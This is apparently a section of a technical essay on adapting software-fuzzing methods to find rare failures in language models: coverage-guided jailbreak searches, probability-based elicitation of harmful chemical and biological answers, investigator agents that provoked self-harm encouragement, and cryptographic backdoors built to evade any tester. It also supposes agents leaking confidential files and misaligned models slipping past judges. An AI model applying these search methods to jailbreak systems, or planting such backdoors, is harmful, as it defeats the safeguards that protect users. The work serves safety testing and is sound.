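### Jailbreak prompts and neuron coverage

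Zhou and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary prompts and then added 500 prompts of another kind. The table shows how much neuron coverage in the attention layers increased, relative to its original value.

| Model | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
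|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

On every model, jailbreak prompts activated more new neurons than paraphrases did. A tester would want this result, since paraphrases add little to a test.

The results don't show that the new neurons were related to the failure of the model's safeguards. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no safety training, and so no safeguards to defeat, yet jailbreak prompts still raised coverage two to three times as much as plain harmful requests did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in these models the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreak prompts may be responsible. The same could be true of much of the increase in the other two models. The study didn't test whether a long, oddly worded but harmless prompt would activate just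 as many new neurons.

They also trained a classifier to recognize jailbreak prompts from the number of active neurons in each block. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% over three models and six collections of prompts. Training it required 2,500 labeled attack prompts. The classifier shows that activations contain information about known attacks, but a tester looking for an unknown kind of failure would have no labeled examples to train on.

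### Using neuron coverage to guide a search

Zhou and colleagues also compared two small searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in work they describe as preliminary. Both searches started with five jailbreak prompts, and GPT-4 wrote ten variations of each. The guided search used the variation that increased coverage most as the next seed, while the other picked the next seed at random. After five rounds, each search had produced 250 new prompts.

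The guided search was more successful in every round. Its counts of successful prompts were 6, 11, 19, 24 and 32, compared with 2, 2, 6, 9 and 12 for the random search. The paper doesn't make clear whether these counts are cumulative. If they are, the final success rates were 13% and 5%. If each count covers a single round, the rates were 37% and 12%.

The first-round advantage of 6 to 2 probably came from chance variation in what GPT-4 wrote, because both searches began with the same five prompts and coverage could influence the choice of seeds only after the first variations existed. Chance may also explain some of the later gap. Those starting prompts were already jailbreaks, so the search tested whether coverage could help find more failures near known ones, not whether it could help find a path from harmless prompts to a rare failure.

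In a larger experiment, Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. For classification tasks, they counted how many of the new texts changed the model's answer. For translation and summarization, they measured the change in BLEU, which scores how closely an output's wording matches a reference text.

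| What guided the search | Changed answers | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random mutation) | 1,589 | −7.11% |
| Neurons above a threshold | 1,604 | −7.56% |
| Neurons outside their usual range | 1,815 | −7.94% |
| Neurons above their usual range | 1,801 | −7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | −10.65% |

Simple neuron coverage hardly helped. Combining all three criteria produced 29% more changed answers than random mutation and lowered BLEU about one and a half times as much. So activations can provide some guidance, at least when the tester combines several measures of them.

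But the comparison may overstate the benefit of coverage. The random search apparently mutated only the original texts, while the guided search also mutated texts it had saved, so changes could accumulate. A text is more likely to confuse a model, or to have changed its meaning, after five rounds of synonyms and repetitions than after one. A search that saved the same number of texts, chosen at random, would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of repeated mutation.

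This control is especially important because the published algorithm measures coverage for all the mutations of a seed together. If the group covers anything new, the algorithm saves every mutation that left the model's answer unchanged, including any that contributed nothing to the new coverage.

The failures were also common. Random mutation changed the model's answer about once every six tries, so a tester could find plenty of failures without guidance. Saving intermediate inputs matters most when failures are too rare to find by chance, and neither experiment tested that situation.

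Finally, measuring coverage takes time. With all three criteria, the guided search took about 265 seconds for classification and 7,702 seconds for translation and summarization. Random mutation would have needed roughly 2,900 more texts to match the guided search's 2,045 changed answers. The study doesn't report a running time for random mutation alone, so it doesn't show which search would have found more failures in the same time.

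### Signals from outside the model

Testers who use a company's hosted model usually can't see its activations. People who fuzz servers and household devices often face a similar restriction, and they have found signals in the responses to use instead.

AFLNet, a fuzzer for network servers that Van-Thuan Pham and colleagues published in 2020, uses the status codes that servers send back. An FTP server, for example, replies with code 331 when it has accepted a username and needs a password, and with 230 when the user has logged in. AFLNet treats these codes as signs of the server's current state and saves sequences of messages that lead to new states. (It also uses edge coverage where it can.)

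A sequence that produces 230 is a useful stepping stone because many of the server's commands work only after login. The codes come close to meeting all three conditions, because the protocol's designers chose them, there are only a few dozen, and a fault in one of these commands can be reached only after a successful login.

Snipuzz, a 2021 fuzzer for internet-connected devices, works without access to the device's code. It removes the bytes of a message one at a time and groups neighboring bytes whose removal produces the same kind of response. For instance, if removing any letter of a command's name gives "unknown command", those letters probably belong together. Snipuzz then mutates each group as a unit. In effect, it uses the device's responses to infer which checks a message passed or failed.

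Hosted language models also return status information, but much less of it. Typically, a label gives the reason a response ended, such as the model finishing, reaching the length limit or calling a tool. A search would trigger all these labels within minutes. The tester could add a label for whether the model refused, but this label would have the same problem as the yes-or-no flag described earlier.

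### Topics and distances between texts

A tester can create more categories by dividing responses into topics, perhaps using a second model to assign them. With 20 topics and ten writing styles, the search would have 200 combinations to find. The tester can keep that number manageable, but has to invent the categories, whereas branches already exist in a program's code. If the tester doesn't think of a topic, nothing would guide the search toward it. Each category also contains an enormous range of responses, so one harmless answer about chemistry would mark its category as covered without showing much about the other answers in it.

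Topics are partly connected to failures. If a list of topics includes chemistry, instructions for making a poison will always fall under it. A tester who already knows which topic is dangerous can search there, but the list alone doesn't show which topics are dangerous.

Text embeddings avoid the need for a list. An embedding is a long sequence of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and the model is designed to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A fuzzer could save a prompt whenever the embedding of its response is farther than a set distance from the embeddings of all earlier responses. The tester has to choose that distance, which raises the same problem as choosing a threshold for neurons.

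TensorFuzz coverage, one of the criteria that Zhou and colleagues tested, applies this rule to a model's internal values. On OPT-125M, adding jailbreak prompts increased the number of separate groups in the attention layers by 84%, compared with 28% for paraphrases of ordinary questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the increases were 25.3% and 24.9%, so the criterion treated the two kinds of prompt as almost equally new. Zhou and colleagues chose a different distance for each model, and a better choice might have separated the two kinds on Llama 2. But a tester looking for unknown failures would have no labeled attacks to check that choice against.

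A distance rule also makes it too easy for a search to find something new. If a model writes lists of unrelated words, almost every response can be unlike all earlier ones, just as a program that repeats its input prints something new for each new input. The rule can still miss a dangerous response that is very close to a safe one. Two answers about a medicine could be identical except that one gives the dose as 50 milligrams and the other as 500. Their embeddings would be almost the same, so if the safe answer came first, the search would probably discard the prompt that produced the dangerous one.

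### An agent's tool calls

A language model that works as an agent can call tools, such as a search engine or an email program, through the software around it. The software returns the results, and the model then selects the next tool to call. The record of these calls is discrete, and a tester can usually read it even when the model's activations are hidden.

The tester can treat a move from one tool to the next as an edge. Suppose an office assistant can search messages, read files, send email and delete files, and the tester gives it four tasks:

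| Task | Tool calls | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize today's messages | search, read | start→search, search→read, read→end |
| Forward the latest invoice | search, read, send | read→send, send→end |
| Tell Ana I'll be late | search, send | search→send |
| Remove old drafts | search, delete | search→delete, delete→end |

These divisions are fairly natural, since the agent's developers created the tools and the agent has to choose among them. Their number is also manageable, since 20 tools give 441 possible pairs, counting the start and end of a task. If 441 is too few, the tester can add counts or record sequences of three calls.

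For some failures, the calls are also necessary. An agent can't email a confidential file to a stranger unless it calls the email tool. If it first has to find and read the file, a run in which it reads the file but sends nothing is a stepping stone to that failure, like the input "bo" in the first example.

The next mutation may not preserve this progress. Rewording the task, for example, might cause the agent to stop reading the file. To avoid this, the tester can save the transcript and a copy of the files and messages right after the agent reads the file, then let the agent continue from there many times. This gives later steps more chances to occur, but the tester still has to estimate how often the original prompt leads to the saved point.

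Tool calls can also differ between runs of the same task, so a new pair would need retesting, like any other result from a language model.

Tool names also leave out the arguments, so sending an invoice to a customer and sending a password to a stranger both produce read→send. To distinguish them, the tester has to record something about the arguments, such as whether the recipient is outside the company or the file is confidential. Recording every address and filename would make almost every call new, so the tester has to decide which differences matter, as an IJON user does when annotating a variable.

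The problem is worse for an agent that does everything through one general tool. Coding agents often work through a command line, and their record may show only a series of commands. The tester can recover some useful distinctions by recording which programs each command starts, which files it changes and whether it connects to the network. However, a script that the agent writes itself can still hide many different actions behind a single command.

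Tool calls don't reveal failures that occur only in an agent's text. If an agent searches for a drug, reads the right page and then reports the wrong dose, it makes the same tool calls as it would in a correct run.

In some tests, a fuzzer can use ordinary edge coverage from the software the agent interacts with. Suppose an agent is testing a bank's customer-service system in a simulation. The agent's model has no useful branches, but the simulated bank is normal software, with checks for account ownership, transfer limits and passwords. If the tester instruments that software, a task that leads the agent to pass one of these checks for the first time will execute a new edge. The fuzzer can then save the task without anyone specifying in advance which check the agent might get around.

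## Graded scores as partial progress toward a rare behavior

A language model assigns a probability even to a response it almost never produces. A tester who can read that probability can compare two prompts even if neither has ever produced the response.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, its probability is 0.01^5, or 10^−10. A tester would have to sample ten billion responses on average to see it once, which would take about 19 years at 1,000 queries a minute.

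The tester can instead append the five tokens to the prompt and run the model once on the whole text. That one pass gives the probability of each of the five tokens given the text before it. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying such small numbers. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the log-probability of the five-token response is about −23.

If a change to the prompt makes one token ten times likelier, the log-probability rises by 2.3. Further changes might do the same for the other tokens:

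| Tokens raised from 0.01 to 0.1 | Log-probability | Average samples to see the response | Time at 1,000 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23.0 | 10 billion | 19 years |
| 1 | −20.7 | 1 billion | 1.9 years |
| 3 | −16.1 | 10 million | 1 week |
| 5 | −11.5 | 100,000 | 1.7 hours |

A tester who sampled 1,000 responses at each stage would probably never see the target and so could not tell the last prompt from the first, but the log-probability increases with every improvement.

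### A target written in advance

Log-probability resembles branch distance, which also changes before an input passes a check. It also avoids the problem of the yes-or-no flag, because a model normally gives every token a probability above zero, and almost any change to the prompt changes those probabilities slightly.

But Angora gets a goal from each unexplored branch, whereas the tester of a language model has to write the target response.

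The tester also needs access to the probabilities. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate them, but a company that hosts a model decides whether to return them. A tester who receives only text must rely on sampling.

Even with full access, one target rarely covers everything the tester is worried about. A model that recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine might write "take 500 milligrams", "the usual dose is 500 mg" or "half a gram is fine". The probability of the behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all such responses. There are far too many to list, so the tester has to estimate the total.

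### What zero failures can show

The simplest estimate is the share of sampled responses that show the behavior. If the behavior has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n samples without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. With 1,000 samples, the limit is 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million samples of a single prompt, or about two days at 1,000 queries a minute.

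This limit is the same for every prompt that produced no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an estimate of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. A search depends on ranking prompts by how close they are to a failure, which is impossible when every estimate is zero.

### Sampling from a less safe model

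Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate how often rare events occur with fewer samples. The tester samples from a second model, called the proposal, that produces the behavior more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

Suppose a behavior consists of only two responses, to which the target model gives probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001. The behavior's total probability is then 0.00011, so the target would produce it only about once in 9,000 tries. The proposal produces each response half the time. The tester weights each sampled response by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, so the more common response counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 and the rarer one as 0.00002. The average of these weights is 0.00011, which matches the behavior's total probability under the target.

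In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created proposal distributions by shifting a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Their data also show that many prompts have a small chance of failure that a brief test would miss. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests.

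A day's budget of 1.44 million queries would cover 144 prompts at 10,000 samples each, or 2,880 at 500 each. That is a large improvement, but the method requires the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues used these estimates to measure how slight changes to a prompt affect the probability of a harmful response. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful responses more likely. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12 for the original wording and 0.0015 for the most harmful rewording.

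10,000 ordinary samples are not enough to check the lower figure, and the higher one is the most extreme of 25. Still, jumps this large can help a search, because a single mutation can achieve what might otherwise take many small steps. But if the score changes so abruptly between similar prompts, a good score for one prompt is less useful for predicting the scores of similar prompts, and a search depends on those predictions.

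### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling still has to produce some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton tested whether one can estimate how often a failure occurs without any examples of it. They studied how often a random input makes a particular target token the model's most probable next token, which is a narrower problem than how often a model gives a harmful response. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as random Python tokens or Spanish words.

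For each model and kind of input, about 4.3 billion samples gave the true probabilities, and 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 served as targets. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 model calls per target, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

Two of their methods used importance sampling and favored inputs that raised the target token's logit, the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The logit rises before the token becomes the highest-scoring one, so it measures partial progress much as a branch distance does.

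Another method collected activations from ordinary inputs instead of searching for a successful one. It split each activation into two parts and paired every first part with every second part. With n activations, this gives n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. It then counted the combinations that would make the target token the model's top prediction. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

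Both approaches did better than an optimal constant guess, which stood in for ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's error measure couldn't handle. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the same models and inputs with an error measure that allows estimates of zero. The importance-sampling methods often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens. The method that recombined activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

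Their own method splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It scores each activation by the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit. It discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly while keeping them above the current cutoff. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each of six cutoffs, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With a thousand activations at each level, the method would use 6,000 in total, plus the computation needed to change the copies. Ordinary sampling would need a million tries to see the event once. As with a fuzzer's k/p, the number is smaller because the method needs to pass only one condition at a time.

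The new method was less biased than the others, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated performed best. That method could be the better choice for a safety test, where missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm.

These methods are less useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. An activation that would make the model output the target token may not correspond to any prompt a person could write. So a tester might learn that a failure has a one-in-a-million probability without having any prompt to start from. The experiments also do not show that the methods work on large models or on behaviors longer than one token.

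### Saving unfinished responses

A model writes a long response one token at a time, so unfinished responses can serve as intermediate steps toward a rare behavior. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way. The algorithm pauses the model at intervals, sorts the unfinished responses into groups, and makes extra copies of those in promising groups. It gives each copy a smaller weight so that the copying doesn't inflate the estimate.

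Suppose ten unfinished responses have a weight of 0.1 each, and one looks promising. The algorithm could continue with five ordinary responses and five copies of the promising one. The ordinary ones would share a weight of 0.9, or 0.18 each, and the copies would share 0.1, or 0.02 each. If two of the copies end in the target behavior and none of the ordinary responses do, the estimate is 0.04.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the algorithm groups the responses. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier. A search for prompts has no such guarantee, and a misleading score can send it in the wrong direction.

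The method was tested on a small model that writes children's stories, with toxic stories as the target. For one prompt, the true probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 × 10^−5. Grouping unfinished stories by their toxicity so far gave an average estimate that was 49.7% off. Grouping the early text by the model's internal values, then switching to toxicity scores later, reduced the error to between 1.0% and 4.3%.

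These are errors in the average of 40 runs. Estimates from individual runs varied by more than the probability itself, and the better versions were at most about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The version that used only toxicity scores was less efficient than ordinary sampling. A story's first sentence is usually not toxic, even if the story becomes toxic later, so its score is little help in predicting what follows.

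*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that starts from a complete response to a fixed prompt, proposes edits to the response, and accepts only some of them. Both approaches explore the responses a model might write to one prompt, so a tester would still need a way to choose the prompt.

### Scoring a large set of prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses graded scores to predict failures that a small test would miss. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces a given behavior. It then predicts the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts from a test of only 1,000.

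They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative log-probability of the best prompt shrinks by roughly the same factor. For example, if the best of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 and the best of 1,000 has 10^−6, the negative log-probability (base 10) has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 would have a probability of about 10^−4.5, or 0.00003, and the best of 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or 0.0004.

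For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fixed one harmful response for each substance and scored every prompt by the probability of that response, which they could calculate in a single pass with little compute. They fitted the pattern to the ten highest scores in each small test. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time.

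They acknowledge that using a fixed response misses responses that give the same instructions in different words. As a check, they sampled responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. This took at least 100 samples per prompt, compared with one pass for the other method, so they used only 10,000 prompts. The highest probabilities often followed a similar pattern, with some noise, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the maximum would exceed 0.5.

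A forecast can help a tester divide a budget even before the first failure. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between an expensive model that wrote better prompts and a cheap one that could write more. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

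The forecasts depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones. A search that mutates its best prompts changes that source as it goes, so the forecasts may not apply to it.

### Training a model to search

A tester can train a model to search for prompts instead of starting a new search for each behavior. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to take a description or example of a target behavior and write prompts to elicit it. The investigators learned first from examples, then through reinforcement learning based on how well their prompts worked. A further stage pushed them toward strategies they hadn't already used. They succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and elicited false statements 85% of the time in a test of hallucination.

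Reinforcement learning, like any other search, has difficulty with rare behaviors. If none of the investigator's prompts produces the behavior, they all earn the same reward and the investigator learns nothing. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes this problem and the lab's solution, the propensity bound. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

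Like importance sampling, the propensity bound uses responses from a separate proposal model. In the earlier example with two responses, the tester could compute such a bound by averaging the logarithms of the corrected values 0.0002 and 0.00002 instead of the values themselves. The result, −9.67, corresponds to a probability of 0.000063, which is below the true 0.00011 because an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. If a new prompt makes both responses ten times likelier, the bound rises by 2.3, just as the log-probability of a single response would.

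The investigator therefore gets a higher score for a better prompt even if the target model has never shown the behavior in an ordinary run. In the talk's example, an investigator found a prompt from a simulated depressed user that led a Qwen model to encourage self-harm.

With the bound, the investigator still has to describe the behavior but doesn't have to write an exact response. If the proposal never produces the kind of response that a prompt makes more likely, the bound stays low and the investigator gets no credit for the prompt.

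Transluce has since used automated methods on a larger scale. *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of behavior that these methods elicited from open-weight models, ranging from inventing a user's name to encouraging self-harm. The count shows that automated searches can find many unusual behaviors, but not how much graded scores helped.

*BLOOM-WILT* applies a similar idea to conversations with several turns, without using the model's internal activations. It compares the probability the target model gives a piece of text normally with the probability it gives the same text when instructed to show the behavior. Among continuations that are about equally likely in normal use, it first tries those that fit the behavior. An auditor model also revises its approach after each round of scored conversations. In the developers' tests on four models and eight behaviors, which were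 again chosen beforehand, the method beat their baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations.

### When a higher score isn't progress

Many judges give scores on a scale, but those scores don't necessarily help compare harmless responses. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests has five possible scores from 0 to 1. If it gives every refusal a 0, its scores differ only among responses that already contain something harmful.

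Log-probability has no such flat region, but it can rise because of the wrong part of a response. Suppose the target sentence recommends a dangerous dose, with ten ordinary opening tokens at a probability of 0.1 each, followed by the wrong number at a probability of one in a million. Its log-probability is about −36.8. A prompt that makes the opening certain but leaves the number's probability unchanged raises the score to −13.8, while one that only makes the wrong number ten times likelier raises it to −34.5.

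A search would keep the prompt with the higher score. That prompt makes the exact sentence much more likely, but the model may be no more likely to recommend a dangerous dose. Before the change, it would have worded the dose differently, with the same one-in-a-million chance of getting it wrong.

The tester could score only the probability of the number, given the opening of the response. Jones and colleagues did something similar when they measured the probability of a key term given the words before it in the target. This score leaves out how likely the model is to write those earlier words itself, which matters unless the user can write the start of the response for it.

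A search can also exploit a judge's errors. Suppose the judge scores technical language slightly too high, even in harmless answers. Every prompt that leads to more jargon then looks like progress, and after many rounds the corpus may consist mostly of prompts for harmless technical essays. Checking the best prompts with a different judge helps only if that judge doesn't have the same bias.

In their tests for flattery and false statements, Angell and colleagues took the partial precaution of counting a response as a failure only if it also scored at least 50 out of 100 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. They also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways a judge doesn't detect.

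A score designed for one failure may be a poor guide to others. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the threshold for a toxic story and reusing the samples they had already collected. For one prompt, the change raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4. Two methods with proposals aimed at the original threshold had been within 8% of the right answer, but both estimates for the new threshold were about 60% too low. Their samples contained too few of the milder stories that now counted as toxic. Liu and colleagues' own method, which draws every token from the original model, was off by 1% to 14%.

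### When near misses show nothing

Graded scores can guide a search only if some prompts that are closer to a failure also score higher. A hash removes this connection, as it does for a fuzzer. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. No feasible search could find an input that produces a chosen hash. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives 2^−256, or about 10^−77. Estimating how rare an output is can therefore be much easier than finding an input that produces it.

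Someone who controls how a model is made could hide a failure behind this kind of barrier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one construction, the trigger is a valid digital signature, which is easy to produce with a secret key and practically impossible to forge without it. An almost correct signature is invalid, so it has no more effect than random text.

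They proved that a tester who can only send inputs to the original and altered models has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Since the two models give the same results on every input the tester can find, neither log-probabilities nor a better judge would help.

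The paper also proves stronger results for testers who can inspect the whole model, but only for certain simple kinds of network and under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems. Andis Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), building cryptographic checks into transformers by hand. If the cryptography is secure, a tester can't trigger the backdoor even with full access to the weights. The researchers don't claim the backdoor is impossible to notice, and someone who examined the weights might find signs of the added circuit.

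Such a failure would be extremely rare among ordinary prompts, but the person with the key could cause it every time. Even an accurate estimate of its probability in normal use would therefore not measure the risk from that person.

These results show that no guidance signal based on a model's responses can work for every possible model, but not that ordinary training produces failures of this kind. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each meant to improve its results slightly. A cryptographic check rejects a partly correct input just as it rejects a completely wrong one, so training would probably have as much trouble finding such a check by accident as a search would have getting past it. Failures that arise in ordinary training may still be hard to find, but there is no comparable proof that near misses must reveal nothing about them.

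## Whether saved prompts help later search

Saving a prompt helps later search only if its mutations produce failures more often than prompts written from scratch. A mutation of "bo" usually keeps the correct first letter, so a fuzzer that saved "bo" rarely has to find that letter again. No part of a prompt stays correct in this way, because changing one sentence can change how a model responds to all the others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether saving prompts helps.

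### Smooth and rugged landscapes

A search landscape consists of every input's score and the other inputs that can be reached from it with one change. In a smooth landscape, similar prompts have similar scores, so mutations of a good prompt are usually good too, whereas in a rugged one even a slight rewording can produce almost any score. Ruggedness measures how quickly the scores of two prompts become unrelated as the prompts become less similar.

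The standard measure is autocorrelation. A researcher scores a large set of prompts and measures the distance between each pair, usually from their text embeddings. The researcher then calculates ρ(d), the correlation between the two scores across all pairs that are about distance d apart. A value near 1 means that a prompt's score predicts the scores of other prompts at that distance well, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict them.

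*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) applied this to prompts that ask Llama 3.2 to find errors in short statements. Each of the 100 test cases paired a correct statement with a copy that contained one error, such as naming the wrong dynasty as the builder of the Great Wall of China. A second Llama 3.2 model compared each response with the right answer.

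Hintze created two sets of prompts. For the first set, he used a template that told the model to pay attention to certain kinds of error. He filled it with every combination of ten kinds, which gave 2^10 = 1,024 prompts. For the second set, a program generated 1,000 diversified prompts by repeatedly varying saved ones and favoring those whose embeddings were far from their ten nearest neighbors.

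The template prompts all had an accuracy of around 0.5, and their autocorrelation declined smoothly with distance. The diversified prompts' accuracy ranged from almost 0 to more than 0.6. Their autocorrelation was low at short distances, peaked at a distance of about 0.3, and then fell.

To see how this affected search, Hintze simulated someone tinkering with a bad prompt. Each simulation started at one of the 50 worst prompts in a set and took up to 50 steps, each to a randomly chosen prompt within a fixed distance, whether or not it was better. Hintze recorded the highest accuracy along the way, and ran 100 of these random walks from every starting prompt, at 50 different distance limits.

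Among the template prompts, a step limit of only 0.063 was enough to raise the average best accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61, and larger steps didn't improve it further. Among the diversified prompts, accuracy stayed near 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to about 0.54. Hintze concludes that a search in a rugged landscape can't escape a poor prompt through small changes and needs larger jumps.

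### Rugged ground or missing neighbors

The plateau at 0.086 has another possible cause. A walk ended if no other prompt in the set was within the distance limit, and no two diversified prompts were closer than 0.102. At any limit below that, the walks couldn't take a step, so their best accuracy was that of the starting prompt. The closest template prompts were only 0.002 apart.

Limits slightly above 0.102 would have helped only the prompts with a close neighbor. Since the program had favored prompts that were far apart, many may have had no neighbor within the limit until it was much higher. The figure of 0.086 could therefore be little more than the average accuracy of the 50 worst prompts. Someone rewording one of these prompts could have made a much smaller change than any available in the set, but the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have had.

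The walks also chose each step without regard to score, so they would have found improvements even if neighboring prompts had unrelated scores. If a search starts with one of the worst prompts, 20 random draws will probably include a better one. The rise to 0.61 shows that the walks could reach better prompts, but not that scores rose gradually toward them.

To separate these effects, Hintze could shuffle the accuracies among the prompts and repeat the walks. Shuffling destroys any relation between similarity and accuracy but leaves the distances between prompts unchanged. If the plateau remained, it would be due to the spacing of the prompts.

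The autocorrelation doesn't depend on the walks, so it is better evidence that the diversified prompts form a rugged landscape. But a set chosen for variety contains few close pairs, so its correlation at short distances is also the least certain. Half the statements contained no error, so a model that guessed would score about 0.5. The big jump among the diversified prompts was from prompts that apparently prevented the model from doing the task to prompts barely better than guessing.

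### Ruggedness on three tasks

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured ruggedness while improving system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. The three tasks were labeling items in financial text (FiNER), translating descriptions of financial formulas into code (Formula), and carrying out errands in simulated apps (AppWorld).

Their measure, the semivariogram, comes from geostatistics. For all pairs of prompts at about distance d, it is half the average squared difference between their accuracies:

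γ(d) = ½ × average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)².

A pair with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84, for example, contributes 0.0008. In a smooth landscape, γ is small for close pairs and rises slowly with distance. Once the prompts are far enough apart to be unrelated, it levels off at the variance of the accuracies. Zhu and colleagues preferred γ to ordinary autocorrelation because prompts from different search methods formed clusters with different average accuracies, which produced misleading negative correlations.

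They then fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a)),

where c₀ represents measurement noise and c₁ the rest of the variance. The number a, called the range, shows how far the relation between prompts extends. Leaving noise aside, the curve implies a correlation of e^(−d/a), which has fallen to 0.37 at distance a.

| Task | Prompts | Range | Implied correlation at distance 0.1 | At distance 0.3 |
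|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Scores on FiNER stayed related over nearly four times the distance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a rule for telling one group of labels apart often helps with other groups. So ruggedness may differ considerably between tasks, even with the same prompt-search methods.

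These are small samples, and they contain only prompts that had been among the two best at some point in a search. A small change that ruined a good prompt would rarely have entered the sample. Leaving out such sudden drops makes a landscape look smoother than it is, and nobody knows whether it does so equally on all three tasks. (The distances also can't be compared with Hintze's, because the two studies used different embedding models.)

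Zhu and colleagues compared three searches, each producing three new prompts a round for ten rounds. In the simplest, a language model rewrote the best prompt so far, given a summary of that prompt's errors. The second kept two prompts and either combined them or rewrote one. The third, SAGE, used a team of agents that wrote and ran code to diagnose the errors before proposing changes.

| Search | Formula | FiNER | AppWorld |
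|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Rewriting the best prompt | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Combining or rewriting two prompts | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

All three improved greatly on the original prompt, but their results on any task were within two percentage points of each other. The test sets had between 168 and 441 items, so chance could easily account for the gaps, and it isn't clear that either Formula or AppWorld had a winner. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless treat these two equally rugged tasks as having different winners, and conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't determine which search is best.

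The comparison suggests that elaborate ways of changing a prompt add little. It can't show whether saving prompts helped, because all of these searches built on saved prompts. Testing this would require another search using 30 prompts written from scratch.

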